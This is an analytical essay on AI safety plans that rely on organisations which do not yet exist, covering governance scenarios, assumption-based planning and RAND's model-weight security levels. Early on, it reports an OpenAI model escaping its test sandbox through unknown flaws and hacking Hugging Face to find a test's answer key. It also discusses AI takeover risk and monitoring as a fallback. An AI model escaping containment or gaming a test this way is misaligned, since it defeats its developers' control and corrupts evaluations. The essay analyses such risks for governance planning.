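# Actors that AI safety plans rely on but that do not yet exist

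## The plans and the actors they give the work to

Plans for reaching very capable AI safely have multiplied since 2024. Researchers, company executives and think tanks write them, and nearly all depend on some organisation or state to do a large and difficult job. A recent and unusually detailed example is *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published in July 2026. Its year-by-year scenario describes how the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every task, could go well. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments make a deal to slow development and check on each other, which nobody has negotiated in reality. Superintelligence then arrives in 2040, whereas the group estimates it would have arrived in 2030 without the deal.

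In September 2026 the US and Chinese governments set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and agreed to open a channel for AI incidents, according to the White House statement in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House named it the Super Intelligence Dialogue, but the administration now uses "super intelligence" for AI of every kind, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced the launch of the dialogue in November, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. By the end of that month Presidents Trump and Xi had also agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions made with AI, though neither side explained how that would work, as Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans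 in charge of military AI* (2026). None of these steps limits how capable a model either country may build, whereas the deal in the scenario centers on a shared limit of that kind.

### The dangers and the end state

The plans are meant to address severe risks from AI. In *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, a survey from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues list three: takeover by powerful AI systems with the wrong goals, wars that grow out of competition over AI, and the concentration of power in a small group of people. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) add misuse by malicious actors in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence.

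Loss of control means that an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend and they can no longer stop or correct it. A small version has already happened during a test, when an OpenAI model used previously unknown software flaws to break out of its closed test environment and then hacked a separate company, Hugging Face, to look for the test's answer key. The think tank IAPS calls this the first known case of an AI system choosing a target and carrying out an attack from start to finish against its developer's intentions. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, discussed the incident in the podcast interview *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. He thinks loss of control is more likely than not if the present AI race continues, because people would have too little time to understand a strange new kind of system and could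 not follow its complicated work.

Misuse is almost the reverse problem. The system does what its user wants, but the user wants help with something harmful, such as making a biological weapon. Making an AI easier to control does not prevent misuse if the person controlling it intends harm.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) starts from two assumptions that might lead the United States to race to build superintelligence: it would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and states act rationally to survive. The same assumptions also make the race extremely dangerous, because a state that sees itself losing has a reason to attack before its rival finishes. The paper draws the same conclusion about loss of control and about the undermining of liberal democracy, which is one form that concentration of power could take. Rulers today need the cooperation of many officials,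 soldiers and engineers, any of whom may refuse, but a ruler with AI that can do their work would need far fewer of them.

Reducing one of these dangers can increase another. Merging all frontier development into a single project would end the race between companies and give thieves fewer targets, but it would also give whoever runs the project more power than any company has now. Delaney and colleagues find a similar conflict among policies. Better cybersecurity at AI developers is desirable in almost all the strategies they compare, whereas a longer American lead over China looks less valuable in strategies that try to preserve an international balance of power. So planners who agree on the dangers can still disagree about who should do the work, depending on which danger they fear most.

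A plan for AI safety needs to describe the end state it aims for and how the world gets there, not only list dangers to avoid. Writers on AI governance call such an account a *theory of victory*, a term borrowed from military strategy. In MIRI's plan, for example, the end state is that nobody builds superintelligence until people know how to do it without these risks, and the route is an international halt. Both the end state and the route have to be credible. "Every AI company stops of its own accord" describes an end state with no believable route to it. "An unforeseen technical barrier halts progress" would be welcome, but it gives nobody anything to do. A route requires actors because somebody has to bring about the end state.

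### Five plans and the range around them

Three influential essays from 2024 assign that role to different actors. In *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, expected and urged a US government project to build superintelligence. *Machines of Loving Grace*, by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, is mostly about the good that AI could do, especially in medicine, but a short passage on peace and governance gives the strategic work to a coalition of democracies. *The Checklist*, by Sam Bowman, a safety researcher at Anthropic, describes what that company, or another developer in a similar position, would have to get right.

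| Plan | Author and date | Who does the decisive work | Does that actor exist in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness* | Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | A US government project that builds superintelligence | No; private companies build the leading American models |
| *The Checklist* | Bowman, September 2024 | Anthropic, or a developer in a similar position | The company does; whether it has every capacity on the list is another matter |
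| *Machines of Loving Grace* | Amodei, October 2024 | A coalition of democracies with a clear lead in AI | The democracies do; no coalition of theirs does this job |
| *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* | Scher and colleagues, November 2025 | States that jointly halt dangerous AI development and verify the halt | The states do; the agreement and its machinery do not |
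| *AI 2040: Plan A* | AI Futures Project, July 2026 | The US and Chinese governments, through a joint regulatory regime | Both governments do; the regime does not |

The entries differ in scope, from Bowman's account of one developer's share of the work to the terms MIRI's researchers have drafted for the whole world. In four of the five rows, though, the decisive job falls to an arrangement that somebody would first have to create. The exception is the Anthropic row, where the doubt is about what the company can do.

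These five are a sample. Delaney and colleagues distinguish nine "strategic visions", which vary in how and how far governments get involved, how centralised AI development becomes, and how the major powers deal with one another. Strong government involvement, for instance, might mean one national laboratory or many private ones under a strict regulator. Parikh's *Five plans for navigating the intelligence explosion* divides the field into five. Some planners do without a central actor and hope that rival states will hold one another back with threats of sabotage, or that defensive technology will advance faster than the means of attack. That removes the need for one missing institution, but somebody must still make the threats credible or pay for the defences.

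Delaney and colleagues rate each of their nine visions red, yellow or green for feasibility, and separately for its effect on the risks. They call the ratings subjective, and they attribute much of the disagreement between visions to open empirical questions, such as how fast AI will progress and how far it will change relations between states. Separating feasibility from desirability is useful because a plan's admirers easily confuse the two. But a single colour for feasibility doesn't show why a vision is hard to carry out. It may need an institution that nobody has founded, or one that exists but is unable or unwilling to do the job. Someone who wants to help needs to know which of these problems the plan has.

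### Three ways an actor can be missing

A *missing actor* is an organisation, state or group of states that a plan needs but that does not exist or lacks the needed capacity. Capacity includes the will to act, because a government that could do the job but won't is no more use to the plan than one that can't.

The body that would verify MIRI's proposed halt does not exist, and it has no inspectors or treaty behind it. Its planners therefore need to explain who would found it, on what authority and how quickly. Giving a proposed body a name can hide how much of this is unexplained. For example, people have proposed a "CERN for AI", a joint international laboratory modelled on the particle physics centre near Geneva, but the phrase could mean many different things, according to a summary on the LessWrong page of Segerie, who writes about AI governance. The version that looks politically realistic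 is a new laboratory trying to catch up with the leading companies, which probably wouldn't do much for safety. The versions that would help, such as a pause combined with a merger of all the companies, are probably unrealistic. Governments could therefore found and fund a CERN for AI without creating the actor that the safety plan needs.

**The body exists but lacks the powers or the skill.** An agency may have engineers who can recognise a dangerous training run but no legal right to enter the data centre, or it may have that right but no staff who can interpret what they find there. A legislature can grant the missing powers by statute, but it can't supply experienced inspectors that way.

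Companies and states can fall short in this way too. A developer may be at the frontier but unable to protect its *model weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them has the model. Or its *lead*, the time a rival would need to reach its present capability, may be too short. Parikh argues that plans in which one power comes to dominate AI require either a large lead or AI that is easy to control, because otherwise there is not enough time to make systems safe before deploying them. Parikh also allows for AI improving so quickly that even a small initial lead becomes a large strategic advantage. That would settle who dominates, but it would not by itself provide time for safety work. Some company or country is always ahead, but the plan needs one that is ahead by a particular margin, and there may not be one.

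**The body exists but would not act as the plan requires.** This case is the easiest to overlook because the actor is familiar and powerful. *AI 2040* is open about relying on such an actor. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the scenario's text, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that America is wise "by narrative fiat", while every other country has to behave believably, which can include trying to thwart America. The group therefore worked hard to explain why China would agree. Chinese leaders would share many of the American fears, and since China is behind, an enforced tie would suit it. The group offers no comparable defence of Washington's decision, because the exercise assumes it.

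One reader, commenting under the AI Futures Project's announcement, explained what the rule covers. By 2028, American political leaders would have to believe that there is a race to superintelligence and that AI policy and China policy are inseparable. In the reader's experience, politicians think of these as two unrelated subjects. The reader would also have liked some discussion of a more drastic course, in which the US government takes over the AI companies. This is only one person's view of politics, but it identifies a choice by an existing government that the whole scenario depends on, and that government's power does not make the choice likely.

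The distinction matters because work on one kind of gap can leave another untouched. A government can found an agency with money and good drafting, and make it competent with training and equipment, but none of these gives a president a reason to sign a treaty that the president's allies oppose. Evidence about one gap also doesn't settle whether another exists. For example, a statute that lets a government seize a data centre shows that the government has the power, but is little evidence of whether it would use that power. Many plans have more than one of these gaps, and then the lack of will usually makes the others worse, since a government that does not want to inspect AI companies is unlikely to pay for inspectors.

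One can fairly object that any plan worth publishing describes something that does not exist yet, and that a planner who assumed only present institutions and politics would have written a forecast. The AI Futures Project calls *AI 2040* a recommendation, not a prediction. In Axios' *First look* (2026), Kokotajlo defended giving the best advice one has, even to an audience that "is probably not going to listen". Alexander adds an argument borrowed from the economist Milton Friedman that political change comes in a crisis, and that the people who have a workable plan ready get to shape it. On this view, the plan is worth publishing even if the government is unwilling in 2026, because a crisis may make it willing.

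This seems right as a defence of writing such plans, but it is a much weaker defence of relying on them. Suppose a company pushes ahead today because it expects a government project to take charge of safety before the systems become dangerous. The project's existence is then a *load-bearing assumption*, meaning that the plan would have to change a lot if the assumption proved false, and the company is already acting on it. If the project never appears, the company will have made the danger more urgent without providing anyone to deal with it. A planner can reasonably hope for an actor that does not exist, but should be able to say where it would come from and what everyone else should do if it never appears.

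Four actors carry most of the weight in the published plans:

- a company that can keep its models from being stolen and stay far enough ahead to spend time on safety;
- a *national project*, in which one government runs or closely directs frontier AI development;
- a bloc of democracies that acts together;
- an international body that can inspect AI development and forbid some of it.

The actors on this list share problems and depend on one another. A national project would inherit the company's problem with thieves, probably in a worse form, since its models would be a more tempting target. The democracies in a bloc would need the companies on their territory to cooperate. An international body could forbid a training run only if some national government were able and willing to go in and stop it.

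## How to find the actor a plan takes for granted

Few plans list the organisations that must exist for them to work. Readers have to infer these organisations from the tasks planners assign to others and the questions they don't address. Military planners faced a similar problem more than thirty years ago and developed a method for it.

### Load-bearing and vulnerable assumptions

RAND, an American research institute, developed *assumption-based planning* for the US Army as the Cold War was ending. The Army had been planning as much as thirty years ahead by extending current trends into a likely future, which works badly when nobody knows which trends will last. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, proposed starting from something planners can know, namely the assumptions in the plan they already have. The method has five steps:

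1. List the plan's assumptions, meaning every assertion about the future that the plan rests on, written down or not.
2. Pick out the assumptions that are both load-bearing and *vulnerable*. An assumption is vulnerable if some plausible event within the planning period could break it.
3. Define *signposts*, observable events that show an assumption failing or holding.
4. Choose *shaping actions*, which people take now to make an assumption come true.
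5. Choose *hedging actions*, which people take now to prepare for its failure.

Dewar's 2002 book, also titled *Assumption-Based Planning*, illustrates the steps with a dinner date on a restaurant patio. A forecast of rain is a signpost, and booking a table is a shaping action. If the car has been unreliable, taking it to the garage is also shaping, because the repair makes the original assumption more likely to hold. Asking to borrow a neighbour's car is hedging. Hedging takes more imagination, because the planner has to treat a possible failure as certain and work out what would have been worth doing beforehand.

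The same steps could help the company in the previous section that pushes ahead because it expects a government project to take charge of safety, provided someone there notices the assumption. Its signpost might be whether Congress has funded the project by a given date. It could shape the outcome by lending engineers to the officials who would design the project, and hedge by preparing to slow down if the project never starts.

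Unstated assumptions are the hardest to find and often matter most. When Dewar and colleagues examined a draft of the Army's future doctrine, they and its writers agreed on a list of 23 assumptions, eight of them implicit. Of the sample assumptions they published, they considered only the implicit ones arguably load-bearing. One was that American long-range weapons would be effective. They inferred it from how heavily the doctrine relied on those weapons, how badly it would suffer without them, and the lack of any discussion of what to do if they didn't work. A plan that relies on a missing actor shows similar signs. For example, the planners give a regulator several jobs, the plan would fail without it, and nobody discusses what happens if it doesn't exist.

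They also recommend looking for statements that express a choice. Any army would promise to train excellent soldiers, so that promise reveals little about its view of the world. But an army that stresses attack over defence must believe that future wars will favour attack. Similarly, a promise to develop AI responsibly is uninformative, but a decision to leave inspection to an outside body makes sense only if a competent one will exist.

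The military examples assume that an existing actor will survive, whereas the AI plans assume that a new one will appear. Army planners were told to assume that NATO would still exist in fifteen or twenty years, and the draft doctrine assumed there would still be a separate US Army. Something would have to happen to make those assumptions false, but the assumption that a new actor will appear is false if nothing happens, so it is vulnerable from the start. Its most useful signposts are often non-events, such as a legislature ending its session without passing the bill that would found the agency. To recognise a non-event, a planner must have written down when the event was due.

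There isn't much evidence that the method improves plans. Dewar and colleagues concede that nothing could prove it in the short term, and they judge the method by whether planners find it useful. Dewar describes a manufacturing company whose plans, late in 2000, relied on the unstated assumption that the economic boom would continue. The head of planning seemed taken aback when the analysts pointed this out, and the market turned before the company had fully worked through what a downturn would mean. This is only one anecdote, and Dewar helped invent the method. But writing down an unstated actor takes little effort and doesn't require the method to predict anything.

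### Can the "who" carry out the "how"?

Narayanan, Ji and colleagues (2025), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), apply a related approach to AI policy in *AI Governance at the Frontier*. They ask four questions of each proposal: why govern AI, what to govern, who governs, and how. They then compare the answers. Comparing the "who" with the "how" reveals missing actors, because the actors a proposal names have to be able to use the tools it gives them and, in the paper's words, "must exist, now or in the future".

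They tried this on five American proposals: OpenAI's account of its own approach, a framework from three civil society groups, a paper by 24 scholars, a California bill and a framework from four US senators. Each relies for important work on at least one actor whose existence or capacity was open to doubt.

| Proposal | Who gets the work | An actor open to doubt |
|---|---|---|
| *OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk*, October 2023 | OpenAI's own teams, outside testers and a safety board shared with Microsoft | The Superalignment team, which OpenAI later dissolved |
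| *Zero Trust AI Governance*, August 2023 | Congress, federal agencies, AI companies and auditors | Independent auditors with full access to data and models |
| *Frontier AI Regulation*, July 2023 | Developers, governments, regulators and auditors | A regulator able to license frontier models |
| California's SB-1047, February 2024 | Developers, auditors, operators of computing clusters and the state government | A new Board of Frontier Models |
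| *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks*, April 2024 | Congress, an oversight body, developers and providers of computing power | The oversight body, which Congress would have to create or choose |

Four of the five proposals assume that government has enough skilled people for technical tasks such as setting standards. Four also assume that a profession of outside auditors exists, can do the work and has access to the systems. The proposals agree much less about which techniques reduce risk, so people who disagree about techniques may all be relying on the same inspectors and auditors. Narayanan and colleagues cite research that found that auditors lacked sufficient independence and audit standards were poorly defined. They add that carrying out several proposals at once could overburden the actors they all rely on, so a plan can depend on an actor that exists and is competent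 but has no time for the work.

Five cases are too few to represent the field, and the researchers don't claim otherwise. A more serious limitation is that they leave out timing, because the proposals rarely discuss the order in which things should happen. They therefore can't tell whether a proposal's writers thought capable auditors already existed or expected them to appear later. Planners who expect them later need to explain where they will come from, while those who think they already exist may be wrong. The comparison of "who" with "how" is also mostly about ability, although Narayanan and colleagues discuss political will as one of the things ability depends on. A fuller check would cover whether each actor exists, whether it could and would do the job, and by what date.

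The OpenAI case shows why checking once that an actor exists is not enough. The company's 2023 document made its Superalignment team responsible for work on the *alignment* of superintelligent systems, which means getting them to pursue the goals their makers intend. In October 2023 the team had leaders, staff and a mandate, so it would probably have passed any reasonable test of whether it existed. About seven months later OpenAI dissolved the team and folded it into the company's wider research, according to Fortune (2024). OpenAI also closed a team that worked on readiness for very capable AI, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI disbands another team focused on advanced AGI safety readiness*. In early 2026 it broke up a third group and moved its seven members elsewhere, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*.

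Some of the work may well have continued, since in each case OpenAI moved people or tasks to other parts of the company. But outsiders found it harder to follow a commitment once the named team responsible for it was gone. An actor can disappear after the plan is written, and a team inside a company is especially vulnerable because the executives who set it up can close it without asking anyone. A planner who relies on such a team should check regularly that it still has a head, a budget and computing power.

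### Asking what each scenario would need

Another method is to reason backwards from a possible future. In the MIRI research agenda *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) describe four ways the world might respond to advanced AI. For each, they ask what preconditions would make it viable, what its main difficulties are, how people could reduce them, and what a successful end would look like.

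In "Off Switch and Halt", countries build the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development everywhere, and eventually use them. "US National Project" has the American government race to build advanced AI and take control of its development worldwide. Under "Light-Touch", private companies carry on much as they did in 2025. In "Threat of Sabotage", rival states hold one another back by threatening to wreck AI projects that go too far. Barnett and Scher rate each scenario for four risks, including the risk that the world gets stuck in a harmful condition such as a stable global dictatorship.

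| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgement, based mainly on their general descriptions of the scenarios. The best-rated option is a halt, which MIRI favours. The ratings leave out feasibility, although Barnett and Scher list "difficult to implement" among the drawbacks of the Off Switch and acknowledge that there is not enough political will for a halt.

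The questions about preconditions are more useful for finding missing actors. Threat of Sabotage, for example, relies on rival states and intelligence services that already exist, but each state would have to detect a dangerous project and disrupt it before the project gave its owner a decisive advantage. Security at AI projects would have to keep terrorists out while still letting rival governments in. It is hard to see who would keep security at that level, or why a company would agree to it. The version of Light-Touch that relies on better defences needs defensive technology that works in every important domain, and Barnett and Scher doubt that this is possible for biological weapons.

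The agenda lists the challenges a US project would face, but leaves open whether the project would come into being through nationalisation, a new government laboratory or a partnership with companies. It also leaves open who would hold the Off Switch. The holder might be the US government, the UN Security Council or some coalition of states, which differ enormously in what they could do and whom they would answer to. Elsewhere the agenda states confidently what "humanity" should build, which is less useful than an open question because humanity has no staff and cannot sign a contract. When "humanity", "society" or "the world" is the subject of a sentence about a practical task, the reader should ask which organisation would do it.

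### What several conditions cost together

A list of assumptions also allows a rough calculation. In *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* (2026), Michael Dickens makes such a list for the safety plan that Google DeepMind published in April 2025. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out that plan, which covers misuse and misalignment in AI that matches the top one per cent of skilled adults across a wide range of mental tasks. Dickens finds eight conditions that it depends on:

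- AI capabilities improve without unexpectedly large jumps.
- Once stronger capabilities appear, there is enough time to develop safeguards.
- Google, or somebody, can tell which level of capability is dangerous.
- Tests bring out dangerous capabilities where they exist.
- The AI that helps with alignment research is itself aligned, or its misalignment is easy to spot, or people can use it safely anyway.
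- Google stays willing to spend enough computing power on alignment research when other uses would pay better.
- AI that is useful enough to solve alignment does not itself threaten human survival.
- AI short of superintelligence is able to solve alignment.

Dickens gives no probabilities, but argues that all eight conditions are much less likely to hold together than any one of them is to hold. Suppose, for illustration, that each has a 90% chance of holding, independently of the others. The chance that all eight hold is then 0.9⁸, or about 43%, so the plan would probably fail even though each condition would probably hold. For the whole plan to have a 90% chance of working, each condition would need a chance of nearly 99%.

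Alternative routes to safety raise the chance of success, unlike added conditions, which lower it. If three routes are independent and each has a 30% chance of working, the chance that all three fail is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%, so there is a 66% chance that at least one works. That can be higher than the chance of success for a single plan that needs eight conditions to hold, even if each condition is likely.

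Both results assume independence. Correlation raises the chance that all eight conditions hold and lowers the chance that at least one of the three routes works. If the eight conditions always held or failed together, the chance that all of them hold would be 90%. If the three routes always succeeded or failed together, the second and third would add nothing, and the chance of success would be 30%. Most real cases lie somewhere between. Suppose there is a 5% chance of an upheaval that breaks all eight conditions at once, and that they are otherwise independent. Each condition can still have a 90% chance overall, but the chance that all eight hold rises from 43% to about 62%. Now suppose that all three routes need a willing US government, and that there is a 50% chance of having one. If each route then has an independent 60% chance of working, each still has a 30% chance overall, but the chance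 that at least one works drops from 66% to about 47%.

| | Independent | Partly linked | All hold or fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight conditions at 90%, all of them needed | 43% | 62% | 90% |
| Three routes at 30%, one of them needed | 66% | 47% | 30% |

Meeting one condition can also make another less likely to be met, in which case the chain's chance of success falls below 43% and that of the alternatives rises above 66%. This is a reason to choose routes that suit different circumstances, such as one that works if governments cooperate and another that works if they don't.

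Several of the conditions on Dickens's list would tend to fail together. For example, a sudden jump in capability would leave less time for safeguards and could make existing tests obsolete. Google's chances are therefore better than simple multiplication suggests, because multiplying counts some of the same bad luck more than once. Shah and colleagues state the assumption about jumps openly, but they do not assume that progress will be slow. They think AI research done by AI could plausibly speed up so much that there is very little time to react. Dickens's condition about having enough time therefore looks doubtful even by their account. Part of their answer is to let AI take on more of the safety work.

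Dickens's reading is somewhat uncharitable on this last point. Four of the eight conditions concern using AI to solve alignment, which Dickens treats as a requirement of the plan. Shah and colleagues say that their approach may give AI more safety tasks but does not primarily aim to build a system that can do safety research. They also call the approach exploratory and leave new risks from superintelligence to later work. Axios' *It's time to start preparing for AGI, Google says* (2025) likewise describes the paper as a starting point for conversation, not a set of instructions. The plan also includes a fallback, which Dickens acknowledges. If training fails to produce an aligned model, monitoring and limits on what the model can access are supposed to prevent serious harm.

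The condition about Google's willingness deserves more attention than its place in the middle of the list suggests, because both lines of defence depend on it and it is the only condition purely about what an actor will choose to do. A company that cut its safety spending under commercial pressure might well train its models less carefully and monitor them less closely. Even though the two defences use different techniques, they would then fail for the same reason.

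Technical researchers have the same problem with layers of protection. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) calculate that ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together only once in ten billion times if their failures were independent. If the failures were perfectly correlated, that would happen 10% of the time, so ten safeguards would be no better than one. They then compare seven alignment techniques against seven general types of failure and tentatively conclude that the techniques share many of them.

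One of those ways of failing is that nobody will accept the "safety tax", the extra cost or lost performance that a safer system may involve. The two techniques that do best on the other failures are the ones with a high tax. In their comparison of training techniques, Dung and Mai think private laboratories are unlikely to accept it because they would risk falling behind, and suggest that a well-funded public initiative might. Somebody would have to set up that initiative.

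None of the percentages above estimates a real plan's chances. A critic can make almost any plan look hopeless by splitting it into enough small conditions and giving each a 90% chance. The safeguard is to ask how likely each condition is *given that the earlier ones hold*. For instance, somebody is more likely to recognise a dangerous level of capability in time if AI has improved gradually and the tests work. Multiplying these conditional chances gives the right answer whether or not the conditions are independent, but people still have to guess the numbers.

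### Proposing an actor and presupposing one

Defenders of ambitious plans can also appeal to history, since every institution was once missing and people build institutions by first describing them. This argument has some merit, because describing an actor can help bring it into existence. Governor Gavin Newsom's 2024 veto of SB-1047 ended the bill's proposed Board of Frontier Models, but California later passed SB 53, a related and less comprehensive law. The senators behind the 2024 federal framework also turned it into a bill.

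But the reply is based only on proposals that succeeded. Somebody had to propose every institution that now exists, and that would be just as true if most proposed institutions had failed. The history of existing institutions therefore can't show that naming an actor makes it likely to appear. It also doesn't help a planner who needs the actor by a certain date.

A plan proposes to create an actor if it specifies who would found the actor, on what authority, and what first step somebody who already exists would take. If the plan introduces the actor as already able to work, it merely presupposes it. One way to tell the difference is to cross out every step that the new actor itself performs. If any of the remaining steps would help create the actor, the plan is at least partly a proposal. Otherwise, the plan presupposes the actor, however fully it describes what the actor will do.

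One document can propose one actor and presuppose another. SB-1047 proposed a board by placing it inside an existing state agency and giving it regulations to approve. But the bill also required developers to hire outside auditors, which presupposed a profession whose capacity was uncertain. *AI 2040* proposes the terms of a US–Chinese regime in detail but presupposes an American government that wants it. Readers should judge the proposed part by whether its steps would work. For the presupposed part, they need a signpost that shows whether the actor is emerging, and some idea of what to do if it isn't.

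Planners can reasonably leave the work of creating an actor to other people. Shah and colleagues exclude structural risks, which they define as harms that arise from the interaction of many people, organisations and AI systems, partly because these often require new norms or institutions that a developer can't easily supply. They call technical solutions "only half of the picture" and want effective governance, including common standards, to stop companies from competing by cutting back on safety. They are candid about this limit, but they don't say what Google's engineers should do if the common standards never arrive and a competitor releases a less carefully tested model first.

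## A developer that can keep its models from being stolen

One company's careful testing achieves little if someone else can copy the tested model and run it without safeguards. Many safeguards operate outside the model, on the developer's computers, where staff watch for dangerous requests, turn away suspicious customers and can shut the system down. These safeguards don't apply to a stolen copy of the weights, and the developer cannot recall it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND report by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, notes that at least one model that was among the most capable of its time has already leaked irreversibly.

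Theft also shortens the developer's lead, because a thief doesn't have to pay for training. RAND (2024) cited estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, whereas producing about 750 words with a trained model cost less than half a cent.

A thief needs computers to run a stolen model, so a state can do more with one than a small group can. The copy also becomes outdated as the developer builds better models. But a rival state could use even an outdated copy to speed up its own AI research, and a terrorist group may not need the newest model. Weight security also protects only the developer's lead over the best model that anyone can download, and it does not stop rivals from imitating a model by training on its answers.

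How much security a plan needs depends on who has to be kept out. A company that worries mainly about misuse has to stop criminals and terrorists, but a company or government that wants to use its lead over China for safety work has to stop Chinese intelligence, which is far harder.

### Five levels of security

Most discussions of the problem use the same report's scale of five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. RAND based the report largely on interviews with 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government.

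| Level | Attackers it is meant to stop | Some of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers with no particular target | Ordinary commercial security products, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted attempts | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres, outside reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, well-resourced terrorists, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Restricted software for all access to weights, a programme against insider threats, two independent layers of defence |
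| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, vetting of investors, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone with access, eight independent layers |

The step from SL4 to SL5 reflects the attacker's priorities as much as its skill. The top cyber powers can each carry out more than a hundred operations a year of the kind SL4 should stop. SL5 is meant for the handful of operations they care about most, and stealing the weights of a model close to superintelligence would presumably be among them. SL5 is also defined more cautiously than the lower levels. Systems at the first four levels "can likely thwart" their attackers, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of its attackers.

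The hardware limits at SL4 rely on a frontier model's weights filling terabytes, while a text answer fills only a few kilobytes. Suppose a model's weights take up two terabytes and its only outside connection can send 100 kilobytes a second. That is enough for dozens of short answers every second, but sending out the weights would take about 230 days. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought they could work without much harm to legitimate use, and others thought they would be ineffective and very costly.

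SL5 would change how an AI company works. Except when serving users, the weights would stay on a network with no connection to the outside world, and strict rules would prevent even approved staff from taking large amounts of data out of the room. The company would have to make its own hardware and software or get them from an extremely reliable supplier. People who handle sensitive material would get personal protection. If a fault interrupted the service, engineers could not plug in an outside device to fix it, because security would take priority over keeping the product running.

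In 2024, Nevo and colleagues at RAND considered this level of security not yet possible. Some of the necessary equipment did not exist, including a specialised device that would let people use a model without being able to copy it, and developers would probably need help from national security agencies. The RAND team wrote that the missing measures might take "significant time (e.g., five years)" to develop and put in place. Five years from publication would be 2029, but the figure was only an example, and the team doubted that the work would happen unless somebody pushed for it.

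The experts RAND consulted largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed much more about the higher levels. Opinions on defending against the most capable states ranged from thinking SL3 measures would be enough to thinking no system could ever seriously hinder them. Some insisted that at most a few dozen people should have access to the weights, while others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. Public evidence can't easily settle these disagreements, because states rarely reveal their best operations and victims may not notice them for years. A planner can use the levels to specify which attacker a project has to stop, but completing an SL5 checklist doesn't prove that the project would stop that attacker.

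### What developers have promised and reached

Several groups are trying to make SL5 possible. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the nonprofit Institute for Security and Technology, describes a project in which more than 50 participants, including decision-makers at AI companies, data centre operators and chip providers, are drawing up a technical roadmap and a standard. One of the project's two leaders said in a 2025 talk, *Security*, that the goal was to give American AI companies the option of SL5 within three years, by about May 2028. In mid-2025, Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposed a government programme on a similar schedule. Nevo wrote that if national security depended on protecting AI systems from hostile states tomorrow, the United States would still be "years away" from being able to do it.

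The developers' own commitments were well below that. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced stronger security against criminals, terrorists and corporate spies, but excluded state programmes that specifically target the company. Around the same time, according to Nevo, Google DeepMind planned SL2 for models that could substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties. SL2 does not cover well-resourced terrorist organisations, the people one would most want to keep away from such a model. Nevo found no commitment to concrete security measures in OpenAI's framework, even for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Developers often revise these documents, so a planner should check which version is in force.

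A company may also promise a level of security without achieving it, and outsiders have trouble checking because companies have good reasons to keep details of their defences secret. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a commentary from 2026, puts frontier companies at roughly SL3. If that is right, they can stop most criminals and insiders but are two levels short of what a plan needs if it depends on keeping a model from a determined state. The estimate may be too high. The same commentary describes an incident in April 2026 in which unauthorised users reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access. Using a model without permission is much less serious than copying its weights, but a company at SL3 should hold its suppliers to its own standard of security.

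In October 2026, Cathedral, a startup only a few months old, used AI agents to get into Anthropic's business systems in less than 12 hours, according to *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026). The agents reached meeting transcripts, internal messages and details of salaries and job offers. Anthropic said the access was limited to some sales, personnel and IT systems. It also said that its monitoring had noticed part of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it closed off the access the same day. Anthropic said Cathedral did not reach model weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude, according to AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026).

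Cathedral sells security, so it benefits if the break-in looks serious, while Anthropic benefits if it looks minor. But even by Anthropic's account, a small new company spent days failing to break into Anthropic's own software, then got in through software Anthropic had bought from another company. This suggests a weakness in how Anthropic supervised its suppliers. It reveals little about the security of the weights, because a sensible developer keeps them well apart from the system that holds its salary data. The weights' absence from what Cathedral took is not evidence that they are safe, either, since a state would have more time and skill and no reason to report what it found.

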